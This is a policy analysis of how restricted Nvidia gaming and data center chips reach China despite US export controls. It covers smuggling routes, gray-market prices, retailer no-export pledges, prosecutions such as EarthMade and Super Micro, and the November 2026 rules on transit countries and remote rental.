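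Records of purchases by China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), mostly concern data center chips. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 military and government records and named the A100, H100, A800 and H800. The Wire China reported that the PLA requested specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800. It added that the records do not show whether restricted chips arrived. In October 2026, a university with close ties to the PLA bought H200s despite being on a US blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

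*China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) mentions the RTX 4090 once, in a January 2025 notice from the Central Military Commission's logistics department headed "H100 GPUs and 4090 Services". The only machine Burgiss details is a server with eight H100s. "Services" could mean rented computing or be a slip for "servers". Military buyers seem to prefer data center chips when they buy through tenders, but an officer who wanted two gaming cards could get them from a shop without leaving a tender record.

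By far the largest number comes from a tender, which shows only what the buyer wanted. Urumqi Jiangsuan sought 12,000 RTX 4090s and more than 8,000 H200s for a computing center in Xinjiang, in China's far west, according to a news report in the LexisNexis archive. If the company obtained all of them, the RTX 4090s would supply about half as much 8-bit computing power as the H200s. Even delivery would not prove that all 12,000 RTX 4090s were smuggled, because Chinese customers could import them legally until November 2023.

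### Open sale, repair and conversion

Restricted gaming cards are easy to find in China. Steve Burke, the editor of Gamers Nexus, told ChinaTalk that he began his 2025 investigation by typing the names of banned GPUs into the shopping site Alibaba, where "they're everywhere". A trader he calls Vincent asked him whether the RTX 5090 was banned and, when Burke said it was, objected that people could just buy it on the market. Burke's team also bought a smuggled GPU in China, according to Gamers Nexus's summary for the Online Journalism Awards.

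Vincent, a trader, didn't know which cards were restricted, so he can't have been charging extra for the legal risk. American enforcement wasn't causing him trouble in mid-2025. This fits Grunewald and Fist's finding that smuggled data center chips cost little more than legal ones in 2024.

Some of the cards are secondhand. Burke traced one supplier who bought RTX 4090s from private owners in the United States through Craigslist. The potential supply therefore includes any working card a gamer might sell. Export or sales figures for new cards would not include these resales.

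Repair adds to the number of cards in use. Burke says that when a graphics card fails, the GPU itself is usually fine and the fault is often in a part that costs a few cents. The shops Gamers Nexus visited fix such cards, and some add memory for AI customers. The stock of restricted cards in China can therefore keep growing even if few arrive in a given year.

It is also hard to tell how a particular card reached China. An RTX 4090 on a shelf in Shenzhen may have arrived legally during the card's first year on sale. The full RTX 5090 has never had such a period of legal sale, so its presence is better evidence of a breach, unless an exporter used the advance notice procedure. But Burke says factories in China assemble many RTX 5090s. Any that went missing from a factory would reach Chinese buyers without crossing a border as finished cards.

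The best sign that restricted cards reach China in volume is an October 2025 report by Tom's Hardware that production lines there were rebuilding RTX 5090 gaming cards as server cards, with coolers suited to machines that hold several cards side by side. A repair shop can modify a handful of cards a week, but a production line is worth setting up only if its owner expects a steady supply. In June 2026 Wccftech reported on a Reddit photograph said to show pallets of RTX 5090s in China. The boxes came from MSI and Gigabyte and lacked the "v2" label of the version made for the Chinese market. Nobody has verified the photograph, but one would expect bulk deliveries if production lines need a steady supply.

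### What the price shows

In December 2026 several chip sellers told the Financial Times that the price of an RTX 5090 in China had risen from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in five months. That is a rise from $3,000 to $7,500 at the exchange rate used in TechSpot's summary of the report, *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe*.

The size of the premium depends on which American price is used. Nvidia launched the card at $1,999, so the premium over the launch price rose from about 50% to 275%. But the card had become hard to find at that price. In June 2026 Wccftech reported heavy shortages worldwide and said prices could reach $5,000. If Americans are now paying $5,000, the Chinese premium is only 50%.

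On that assumption, the $7,500 price consists of about $2,000 for the card at its launch price, $3,000 for the worldwide shortage and $2,500 for buying it in China. This division is rough because the $5,000 was a forecast and the Chinese figure comes from sellers, who may have quoted asking prices rather than what buyers paid. Even so, $2,500 a card gives smugglers a strong motive. Someone who smuggled twenty cards could make up to $50,000 before expenses.

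At the higher price of $7,500, the card in Knoop and Holtmann's example would also take about three years to pay for itself, compared with 292 days at $2,000. Companies that still buy at this price presumably have few alternatives, or use the card for work worth more than the cheap chatbot service in that example.

Smugglers have also changed their route. According to TechSpot, they used to move complete training servers through Southeast Asia, but late in 2025 they began buying goods in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark and sending them through Hong Kong, a practice that has grown in recent months. The European route mostly carries individual chips, which buyers have to assemble into working systems in China. People in the trade said it had less capacity than the old route and was less reliable. Hindustan Times' *Smugglers reroute Nvidia chips to China through Europe amid US crackdown*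 (2026) adds that smugglers reportedly have less trouble with distributors in Europe, where sales to local buyers attract less scrutiny than sales to buyers in some Asian countries.

Those accounts are mainly about data center chips, but a route for individual chips also suits gaming cards well, because an RTX 5090 is a single item that runs in an ordinary computer.

### Why the price rose

The explanation most favorable to Washington is that enforcement tightened. Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, attributes the disruption of the old route to a requirement that data centers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia get export licenses before they receive Nvidia chips. Nvidia's cut to its list of authorized customers in Asia, reported in July, came around the start of the five months. The smugglers' complaints about the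 European route also support this explanation, since they have little reason to exaggerate how badly their business is going.

However, these measures were aimed at servers, so they would have affected the price of gaming cards mostly indirectly, as buyers who could no longer get servers bought RTX 5090s instead. In that case, the number of gaming cards reaching China might have risen along with the price. Without a count of the cards, the price alone is not enough to tell whether supply tightened or demand rose.

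Demand has clearly been strong. Data center chips became more expensive too, as one would expect if Chinese companies wanted more computing of every kind. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in June that Nvidia's latest hardware was selling on the black market for up to $1.1 million, twice its original cost. By November a rack of B300 chips cost $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The two figures may not refer to the same configuration, so they don't give a reliable rate of increase. Renting GPUs also became more expensive, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without smuggling any.

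The worldwide shortage is in principle the easiest explanation to test, because it should also have raised the price of an RTX 5090 in Taipei or Chicago during the same months. Tighter enforcement against China should have widened the price gap between those cities and Shenzhen. The Chinese price is $5,500 more than the launch price, and if the $5,000 forecast was right, the shortage explains a little over half of that difference.

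### Legal chips that never arrived

Most of the large legal supply that Chinese buyers had also expected never arrived. Of the missing cards, the closest to the RTX 5090 was its Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D v2, which Chinese customs stopped clearing in May 2026. According to Peddie, the ban applied only to that model, Nvidia received no warning, and customs gave board manufacturers no reason. Some analysts guessed that Beijing resented a weakened product sold at a flagship price.

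Peddie considers the card unsuitable for serious AI work, which seems too strong for a card with three-quarters of the RTX 5090's memory and bandwidth. It was a legal substitute for the smuggled card in many small inference jobs until the ban. The ban probably wasn't the only cause of the price rise. The 20,000-yuan price dates from about July, two months after the ban, although cards already in Chinese shops may have delayed the ban's effect.

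The loss of data center chips was much larger. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential licensing records, as announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The records show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved about 880,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. They include 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

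An H200 does 8-bit arithmetic about as fast as an H100, and an MI325X is faster. The approved chips would therefore have supplied more computing power than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Matching the approved chips' computing power would take about 2 million RTX 5090s.

Few of the chips seem to have been delivered. The records, dated May 11, mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped". J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the BIS chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China. According to TechSpot, Beijing had restricted imports and urged Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips.

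US rules allow Nvidia to sell the RTX Pro 5500 in China, according to TechSpot. A data center executive said Chinese companies had ordered about two million, but Nvidia reportedly told them it was unlikely to ship the chip, though it might reconsider after reviewing its China business.

This explanation fits the timing well. Companies that expected H200s or RTX Pro 5500s had reason to wait in the first half of 2026 and to look elsewhere by the autumn. Even a tenth of the approved chips would have given them as much additional computing power as about 200,000 RTX 5090s.

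American enforcement probably raised the price of an RTX 5090 in China, but Beijing's import restrictions and Nvidia's decisions may have raised it at least as much. If Nvidia shipped the RTX Pro 5500 in large numbers and the price of a smuggled RTX 5090 fell back toward the American price, that would suggest the premium came more from a shortage of legal chips than from the risk and difficulty of smuggling.

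## Can shops, manufacturers and prosecutors stop resale?

US export law applies to an RTX 5090 wherever it is, but most people who handle the card have no duty to ask where it is going next. Prosecutors have mainly charged people accused of shipping servers in bulk, because those deals leave evidence such as orders, bank transfers and packing lists. Someone who buys one card in a shop and later sells it to a stranger leaves much less evidence and has usually broken no law.

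### Who is responsible at each step

| Who handles the card | How they could break US law | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and board makers such as Asus | Shipping to a restricted place or buyer without authorization, or supplying someone they know will do so | Distributors' owners, order sizes and delivery addresses |
| Distributor | The same | How many cards each shop orders |
| Shop | Selling a card while knowing that it will go to China illegally | The customer's identity and past purchases |
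| First buyer or reseller in the US | Sending the card to China, or selling it to someone they know will do so | Little beyond what the next buyer tells them |
| Carrier or freight company | Moving the card while knowing that the export is illegal | The paperwork, and sometimes the box |
| Reseller abroad | Sending the card on to China without authorization | The next buyer's identity and address |
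| Buyer in China | Buying a card while knowing that someone exported it illegally | The seller's account of where it came from |

How much a person must know to be liable depends on their role and the penalty. BIS can fine an exporter who sends a restricted card to China by mistake, because civil liability for the export itself doesn't depend on intent. A shop or carrier that only helped is generally liable if it knew about the violation or ignored obvious signs of one. A criminal conviction requires willfulness, which roughly means knowing the conduct was illegal.

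A gamer in Ohio who sells a used RTX 4090 to a stranger for cash is therefore not liable, even if the card is in Shenzhen a week later. If the stranger mentions a customer in Shenzhen and asks for ten more, the gamer has good reason to suspect an illegal export and could be liable for selling them.

Exporters normally have to file an electronic declaration for goods worth more than $2,500 or for any goods that need a license. A single RTX 5090 bound for Japan fell under that limit at its launch price of $1,999, but exceeds it at late-2026 prices. Even when a declaration is required, the government relies on the exporter to describe the goods truthfully, and customs officers can open only a small share of outgoing parcels.

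US law still applies to the card abroad, but American agents can't make arrests there without the local government's help. US prosecutors charged Steven Chang, a former manager at the server maker Super Micro, with smuggling, but he lives in Taiwan and remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Taiwan has also brought its own case, in which prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. The purchase is lawful in Shenzhen, so a buyer there faces less legal risk.

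### The Micro Center pledge

Micro Center introduced its declaration for RTX 5090 buyers at the end of September 2026. A customer in Tustin, California, who was buying a prebuilt computer with the card, posted the form on Reddit. It asks for the buyer's full legal name, address, government photo ID, phone number and email address, according to *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. If someone else will use the product, the buyer must name that person and state where it will be installed and what it will be used for.

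The buyer also promises that the product will stay in the United States. The form reads "no export, no exceptions" (Morales, 2026, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*). This pledge is stricter than the law, which lets an American take an RTX 5090 to Germany without a license.

No export rule seems to require the form. A sale between two people in the United States is not an export, and TweakTown found only federal guidance behind the declaration. Micro Center had not explained why it uses the form by October 3. The company may have wanted to protect itself, since a shop that asks every customer about exports can more easily argue that it didn't know about a smuggler. 凤凰网 also relayed one person's claim that another retailer had asked for a similar but longer form the previous summer.

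Reports differ on whether Micro Center records serial numbers. 凤凰网 said the form buyers sign has no space for one and questioned how much smuggling it could stop. HardverFokusz's *Exporttilalom* (2026) reported that the store manager said the hardware could be traced by serial number. Both could be true, because a shop can scan the serial number at the till and store it with the receipt. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* reported that the manager also had the customer's driver's license scanned to connect the name to the purchase. Niederste-Berg's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* says the form is meant partly to help trace illegally exported cards. Micro Center can therefore probably match a card to its buyer, though the company has not confirmed this.

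Tracing helps only if investigators obtain the card in China, or at least a photograph of its label. Some smugglers remove the GPU and ship it without the rest of the card, including the label. Even a successful trace leads to the first buyer, who may have sold the card honestly. TechSpot raises the possibility that the owner sells it secondhand years later, or that a thief takes it abroad. The form could not help much in either case, because the next owner never agreed to it.

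A signed pledge would be most useful in court, as evidence that a buyer who then sent the card to China knew about the restriction. Criminal liability comes from export law, and a shop can't create it by having buyers sign a form, although HardverFokusz reported the manager as saying that buyers accept such liability.

Two Reddit users also said that Micro Center refuses to sell an RTX 5090 to anyone who has bought one before. If that is the chain's policy, it probably hinders smuggling more than the pledge does, because a smuggler who wanted twenty cards would need twenty different people to buy them. However, Micro Center has only a few dozen stores, and smugglers can buy from other retailers or private sellers.

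### Nvidia's checks on its customers

Nvidia's reported decision in July 2026 to cut its list of authorized customers in Asia was the strongest step by a manufacturer so far. It can work against server buyers, because Nvidia knows who they are and can refuse them scarce chips. Three men allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips for China through Thailand, but Nvidia said they "failed to clear our diligence process" and got no GPUs from the company, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Prosecutors have charged the three, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with conspiracy. Nvidia benefits from publicizing such a case, and it can't know how many other buyers got through.

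If prosecutors' allegations are true, Nvidia's checks failed for some time with Megaspeed, a former customer that it knew well. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors alleged that Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese national, had financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to go to China. The indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). It does not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

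Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that diversion is hard to control because it probably happens at the company's "customer's customer's customer". Gaming cards usually go through even more sales, reaching a gamer on the fourth and a secondhand buyer on the fifth. Nvidia sells the GPU to a board maker, which sells the finished card to a distributor, which sells it to a shop, which sells it to the gamer.

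Nvidia still has some influence over the early part of that chain. If the photograph said to show pallets of MSI and Gigabyte RTX 5090s in China is genuine, the cards probably came from a distributor, a large reseller or a factory, and almost certainly not from gamers buying one at a time. Nvidia could require board makers to report which distributor received each batch, and give fewer GPUs to board makers whose cards keep turning up in China. These measures wouldn't affect single purchases or require gamers to show identification, but they could reduce bulk diversion.

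### The EarthMade case

The largest recent prosecution linked to gaming cards is against Greg Lui, the 38-year-old owner of EarthMade Computer in City of Industry, California. A grand jury indicted him on September 29, 2026, and federal agents arrested him two days later. He is charged with conspiracy to violate the export control laws, smuggling goods out of the country, and conspiracy to launder money. No court has convicted him.

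MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) gives the fullest account of the indictment. Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others used EarthMade to buy servers containing restricted GPUs from American manufacturers. They allegedly gave the manufacturers false documents naming acceptable users and destinations. The servers went first to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where they could be sent without a license at the time, and then to China, where they could not. Two Malaysian companies involved in the shipments paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

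In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, then arranged with a co-conspirator to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that the servers contained GPUs that could not go to China without a license. In March, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official to say that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

The alleged total is more than $300 million. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official goes further than the other officials cited and says Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. If convicted on every count, Lui faces up to 50 years in prison, with 20 for each of the two conspiracy counts and 10 for smuggling.

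Connor reported that the case named both the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 can't have been in the shipments, because Nvidia released it in January 2025 and the alleged conduct ended in 2024. Prosecutors may have listed it as an example of a restricted chip. The shipments could have included the RTX 4090, since the restriction on it was already in force.

The 27 servers almost certainly contained data center chips. They cost about $281,000 each, a typical price for a server with eight H100s, while eight RTX 4090s cost about $13,000 at launch. MyNewsLA and Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, describe only servers. According to Kovar, the Justice Department did not name the servers' manufacturer, but EarthMade's website offered many servers based on Super Micro's equipment. Gaming cards may have played little or no part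 in the scheme, so the $300 million should not be counted as trade in gaming cards.

### Other prosecutions

The ALX Solutions case is better evidence that the same people smuggle both data-center and gaming chips. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, over the company's exports. According to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, US customs checked a shipment the company sent in December 2024 that included both H100s and RTX 4090s. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20 shipments in all.

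Between October 2022 and July 2025, ALX sent goods to shipping firms in Singapore and Malaysia that never paid for them. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid instead, including one Chinese firm that sent $1 million in January 2024. A bank or an auditor can notice such a mismatch without inspecting the goods, but there is no similar mismatch when a reseller buys three cards with cash and carries them in a suitcase.

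The other large cases concern data center chips:

| Case | Goods | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EarthMade | More than $300 million of servers | Owner indicted |
| ALX Solutions | H100s, RTX 4090s and other GPUs | Two people charged |
| Tampa | 400 A100s exported; H100 systems and 50 H200s stopped | Indictment |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | More than $50 million of Nvidia technology and cash seized | A company and its owner pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
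| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large; a further man charged in December 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars' worth of chips, which Nvidia says it did not supply | Three people charged |

Most public information about these cases still comes from accusations. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five of the prosecutions. It found that the records included guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. A guilty plea is good evidence of what that defendant did, but much weaker evidence about anyone who denies the charges.

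In the Tampa case, investigators stopped part of the trade while it was going on, which is rare. The Department of Justice says that the defendants exported 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement disrupted two later exports, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The alleged buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a real estate deal. A seller who checked the company's business might well have questioned why it needed hundreds of AI chips.

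Prosecutors can also charge people who never ship anything. In the Houston investigation, the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* against Benlin Yuan cites the part of the export control statute that forbids conspiring to violate the rules. Prosecutors can use that provision against a financier or organizer if they can prove an agreement to break the rules, which two strangers trading one card usually don't have.

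### What inspectors can miss

Inspectors can count the servers in a data center, but the Super Micro and Houston cases show how unreliable an inspection can be. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, Chang and a Taiwanese broker named Willy Sun. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's site. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors had seen nonworking dummies and that the real servers were already in China.

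The indictment also describes a recording from December 18, 2025, the day before a Commerce Department inspection. It allegedly captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. In November 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts and agreed to give prosecutors information if they ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

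The goods can be disguised in the United States too. In the Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. The Department of Justice says authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper.

These deceptions would be easier with gaming cards, because an RTX 5090 falsely labeled as an RTX 5090 D is harder to spot than a dummy server. Inspectors would also have no single site to inspect. A data center is supposed to keep its servers in one building, while a thousand legally sold gaming cards could be in a thousand homes. An inspector who found that a gamer no longer had the card would still not know where it went.

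### The license requirement for five countries

BIS responded to the use of transit countries with its rule of November 19, 2026, which requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. No license is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting conditions. An American cloud company can therefore still get chips for its Singapore data center without a license.

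This is an improvement for large shipments. EarthMade's 27 servers could leave Los Angeles for Kuala Lumpur without a license, so customs officers had no reason to stop them even though the packing list named restricted GPUs. The alleged crime became visible only when the servers moved on to China. The same shipment would now need a license before it left, and BIS could ask who the Malaysian buyer was. ALX also shipped to Malaysia and Singapore, and the planned route in the Zheng case ran through Thailand.

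The requirement very probably covers the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, since both fall under entry 3A090 and BIS's summary refers to advanced semiconductors in general. It is less clear whether most of these cards can still ship under the exception that requires no advance notice, because the rule's summary doesn't specify whether that exception applies to the five countries. If it does, the new requirement will make little difference to gaming cards. Otherwise, Asus would need a license to supply shops in Singapore, and it couldn't use the exemption for American companies because it is Taiwanese.

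Without an exception, the rule would also be awkward to apply to retail sales. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies to transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. Read literally, it might require a shop in Kuala Lumpur to get a US license to sell an RTX 5090 to a local student. BIS surely doesn't want thousands of such applications, so it will probably have to exempt or ignore these sales.

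Smugglers had also begun moving to European routes before the rule took effect, and no European country is on the list. BIS can add countries, and it has threatened import restrictions and new license requirements for those that tolerate evasion. Adding Germany or France would be much harder politically than adding Malaysia and would affect many more ordinary customers.

### Large shipments and single cards

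BIS has far too few people to follow individual cards. Nvidia doesn't publish how many RTX 5090s it sells, but if it sold 500,000 a year and the export enforcement office spent its entire $87 million budget on that one model, the office would have $174 per card. The administration has proposed doubling the export control staff, but that would still be too few people to track each card.

An inspector can also check more valuable equipment in the same time by inspecting servers rather than gaming cards. One visit to check EarthMade's 27 servers would have covered $7.6 million worth of equipment. A reseller's twenty RTX 5090s would be worth about $150,000 at the December price in China, or one-fiftieth as much.

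Whether BIS's fines can deter a smuggler depends on the chance of getting caught. Here is how likely the maximum fine would have to be to wipe out the expected profit, leaving aside prison and the loss of the goods:

| Shipment | Assumed profit | Maximum fine | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 servers worth $7.6 million | $760,000 (10%) | $15.2 million | 5% |
| 20 RTX 5090s at $2,500 profit each | $50,000 | $374,000 | 13% |
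| 20 RTX 5090s at $500 profit each | $10,000 | $374,000 | 3% |
| One RTX 5090 at $500 profit | $500 | $374,000 | 0.1% |

Someone buying at an American shop in late 2026 could probably make a profit closer to $500 than $2,500 on each card. TechSpot reported in October that the card usually cost more than $7,000 in the United States, and sellers in China quoted $7,500 in December. The $2,500 figure relies on an earlier forecast that the American price would be $5,000, so it may be too high, although a smuggler with a cheaper source could still make that much.

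On these numbers, even a small risk of getting caught would deter small resellers. But a traveler with one card may face a risk of less than one in a thousand, and no agency is likely to demand $374,000 over a single graphics card. The operator of a large scheme has to deal with manufacturers, banks, freight companies and employees, any of whom might keep records or talk to investigators, so if the scheme runs for years, the risk of getting caught is plausibly well above 5%.

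Even so, the evidence that prosecutions deter large smugglers is weak. The EarthMade indictment came almost two years after the last payments it describes, when the servers had allegedly long since reached China. The sticker swap in the Super Micro case happened four months after the ALX arrests were in the news. People who expect to make millions may accept the risk, or may live where American prosecutors can't reach them. The license requirement for transit countries seems more promising than longer sentences because it gives officials a chance to stop a shipment before it leaves.

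Gaming cards are hardest to police when they are shipped in lots of about twenty to a few hundred. These lots are too small to attract much investigation, but a workshop that receives one every week can build a useful number of AI machines. Checks on distributors and freight companies might catch some of these shipments, particularly if board makers tracked where each batch went. Pledges that a shop has its buyers sign would catch fewer, since they cover only that shop's buyers.

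Losing single cards matters much less than losing servers. If EarthMade's 27 servers held eight H100s each, they contained 216. By Epoch AI's measure, 1,000 travelers carrying one RTX 5090 each would bring China about 420 H100-equivalents, slightly less than two orders the size of EarthMade's.

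## Can rental over the internet be controlled?

The United States can probably control rentals of hundreds of AI chips at a time, because relatively few companies offer them and those companies need a steady supply of new hardware. It has almost no control over someone in China who rents a single RTX 5090 in a stranger's computer in Ohio. No US export rule normally forbids that rental, and the remote-access rule that BIS adopted in November 2026 applies only above the equivalent of about 1,800 such cards.

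### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

Export controls apply when an item moves to another country, or when its user or use changes there. Renting a chip over the internet did not count as either. The customer sends data, and the chip processes it and returns the results without leaving the data center.

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations do not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. It reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also did not consider it an export to let a foreigner run a program on an American server, provided the person could not download the program or receive its code.

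Both opinions came years before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted AI chips. After it did, a Chinese company's legal position depended on whether it owned the hardware. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad to November 2023. Such a company needed a license to buy H200s for its own building in Malaysia, but it could rent them there from a Malaysian company without one.

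Some firms specialized in remote rental. Megaspeed, now better known for the smuggling allegations against it, installed Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based largely on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an older order, but BIS does not appear to have finalized either requirement.

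The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made some chip buyers certify that they would not pass on restricted computing power, including through cloud access. For shipments above 253 million TPP, the rule required BIS to receive the certification before the first export, according to JD Supra. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

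BIS's May 2025 policy statement was narrower and addressed training models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS has apparently not withdrawn it, but it has little effect on ordinary commercial rentals because it doesn't cover, for example, a Chinese company that wants to build a shopping assistant.

Congress considered giving BIS clearer authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government extend export controls to remote use of an item if that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, argued that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Mike Lawler's office, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026).

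The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action by June 2026, so the bill appears to still be in committee. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

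### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new section, § 744.24, still does not control renting itself. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip when the sender has "knowledge" that the chip will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

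The remote-access control applies to foreign data centers "wherever located", depending on who their customers are. The license requirement for shipments to five countries is a separate measure. Some news reports confused the remote-access control with other parts of the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described new restrictions on data centers in arms-embargoed countries, and TechSpot's subheading referred to remote access in five countries.

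"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data center or across "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The table uses the TPP figures given earlier to show how many chips reach the limit.

| Chip | Number that reaches 12 million TPP | Their combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
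|---|---|---|
| H200 | 760 | 3,650 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,790 | 3,210 |
| RTX 4090 | 2,270 | 2,290 |

A customer can do a lot of AI work below this limit. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H200, so the same training run on 760 H200s would have taken about five months. For inference, 1,790 RTX 5090s could answer about 115,000 short requests at once, if each card performed as well as the one Knoop and Holtmann tested with a small model.

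The limit is also easier to stay under when running models than when training them. A training run split between two unconnected sites loses most of its efficiency, but a chatbot company can send half its users to each site without them noticing a difference. Two separate data centers that each provide 11 million TPP would apparently both be exempt.

The rule covers only chips in entry 3A090 and the computers and related items that contain them. A foreign data center using RTX 5090 Ds would therefore need no license under this section, however many Chinese customers it had. The same appears true of the H20, which falls below the 3A090 limits but outperforms the H100 at generating answers.

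Before a sale, whoever ships or transfers the chips must apply for any required license. If a data center that already has the chips starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, BIS requires the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer to get a license. A change of use counts as a transfer, so this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase.

**Chips already installed.** A data center that was providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before November 19, 2026 has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". BIS had been more lenient in May 2026. Data centers that had received chips without a valid license could keep using them until BIS said otherwise, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

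BIS may have chosen to threaten future restrictions because its legal case against existing rentals is uncertain. An operator who bought chips lawfully and has rented them to the same customer for two years can argue that nothing has been exported or transferred since. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals "significant but contestable". But a growing data center needs new chips every year or two, so the threat may work even if BIS would lose in court.

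Data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect ownership or control from China or another listed country. A billing address is clearly not enough. If a customer is registered in Singapore, for example, the provider has to trace its ownership through any parent companies.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. This spares a large and mostly harmless business but makes enforcement harder, because recommender systems and chatbots can run on the same chips. A provider would have to rely on the customer's account of the work or monitor it closely enough to tell the two apart.

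This is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the threshold.

### A large data center in Malaysia

If a Malaysian company rented 2,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer, the chips would total about 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit. The company would therefore need a license to keep providing the service, and a supplier that knew about the contract would need one to ship more chips. An American owner could avoid the separate license requirement for Malaysia but would still need a license to serve this customer.

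The Chinese developer is fairly likely to be detected if it rents in its own name. Two thousand H200s fill 250 servers, and renting them leaves records in the contract, invoices and network traffic. Suppliers also know roughly how many chips the rental company has bought and can ask who uses them.

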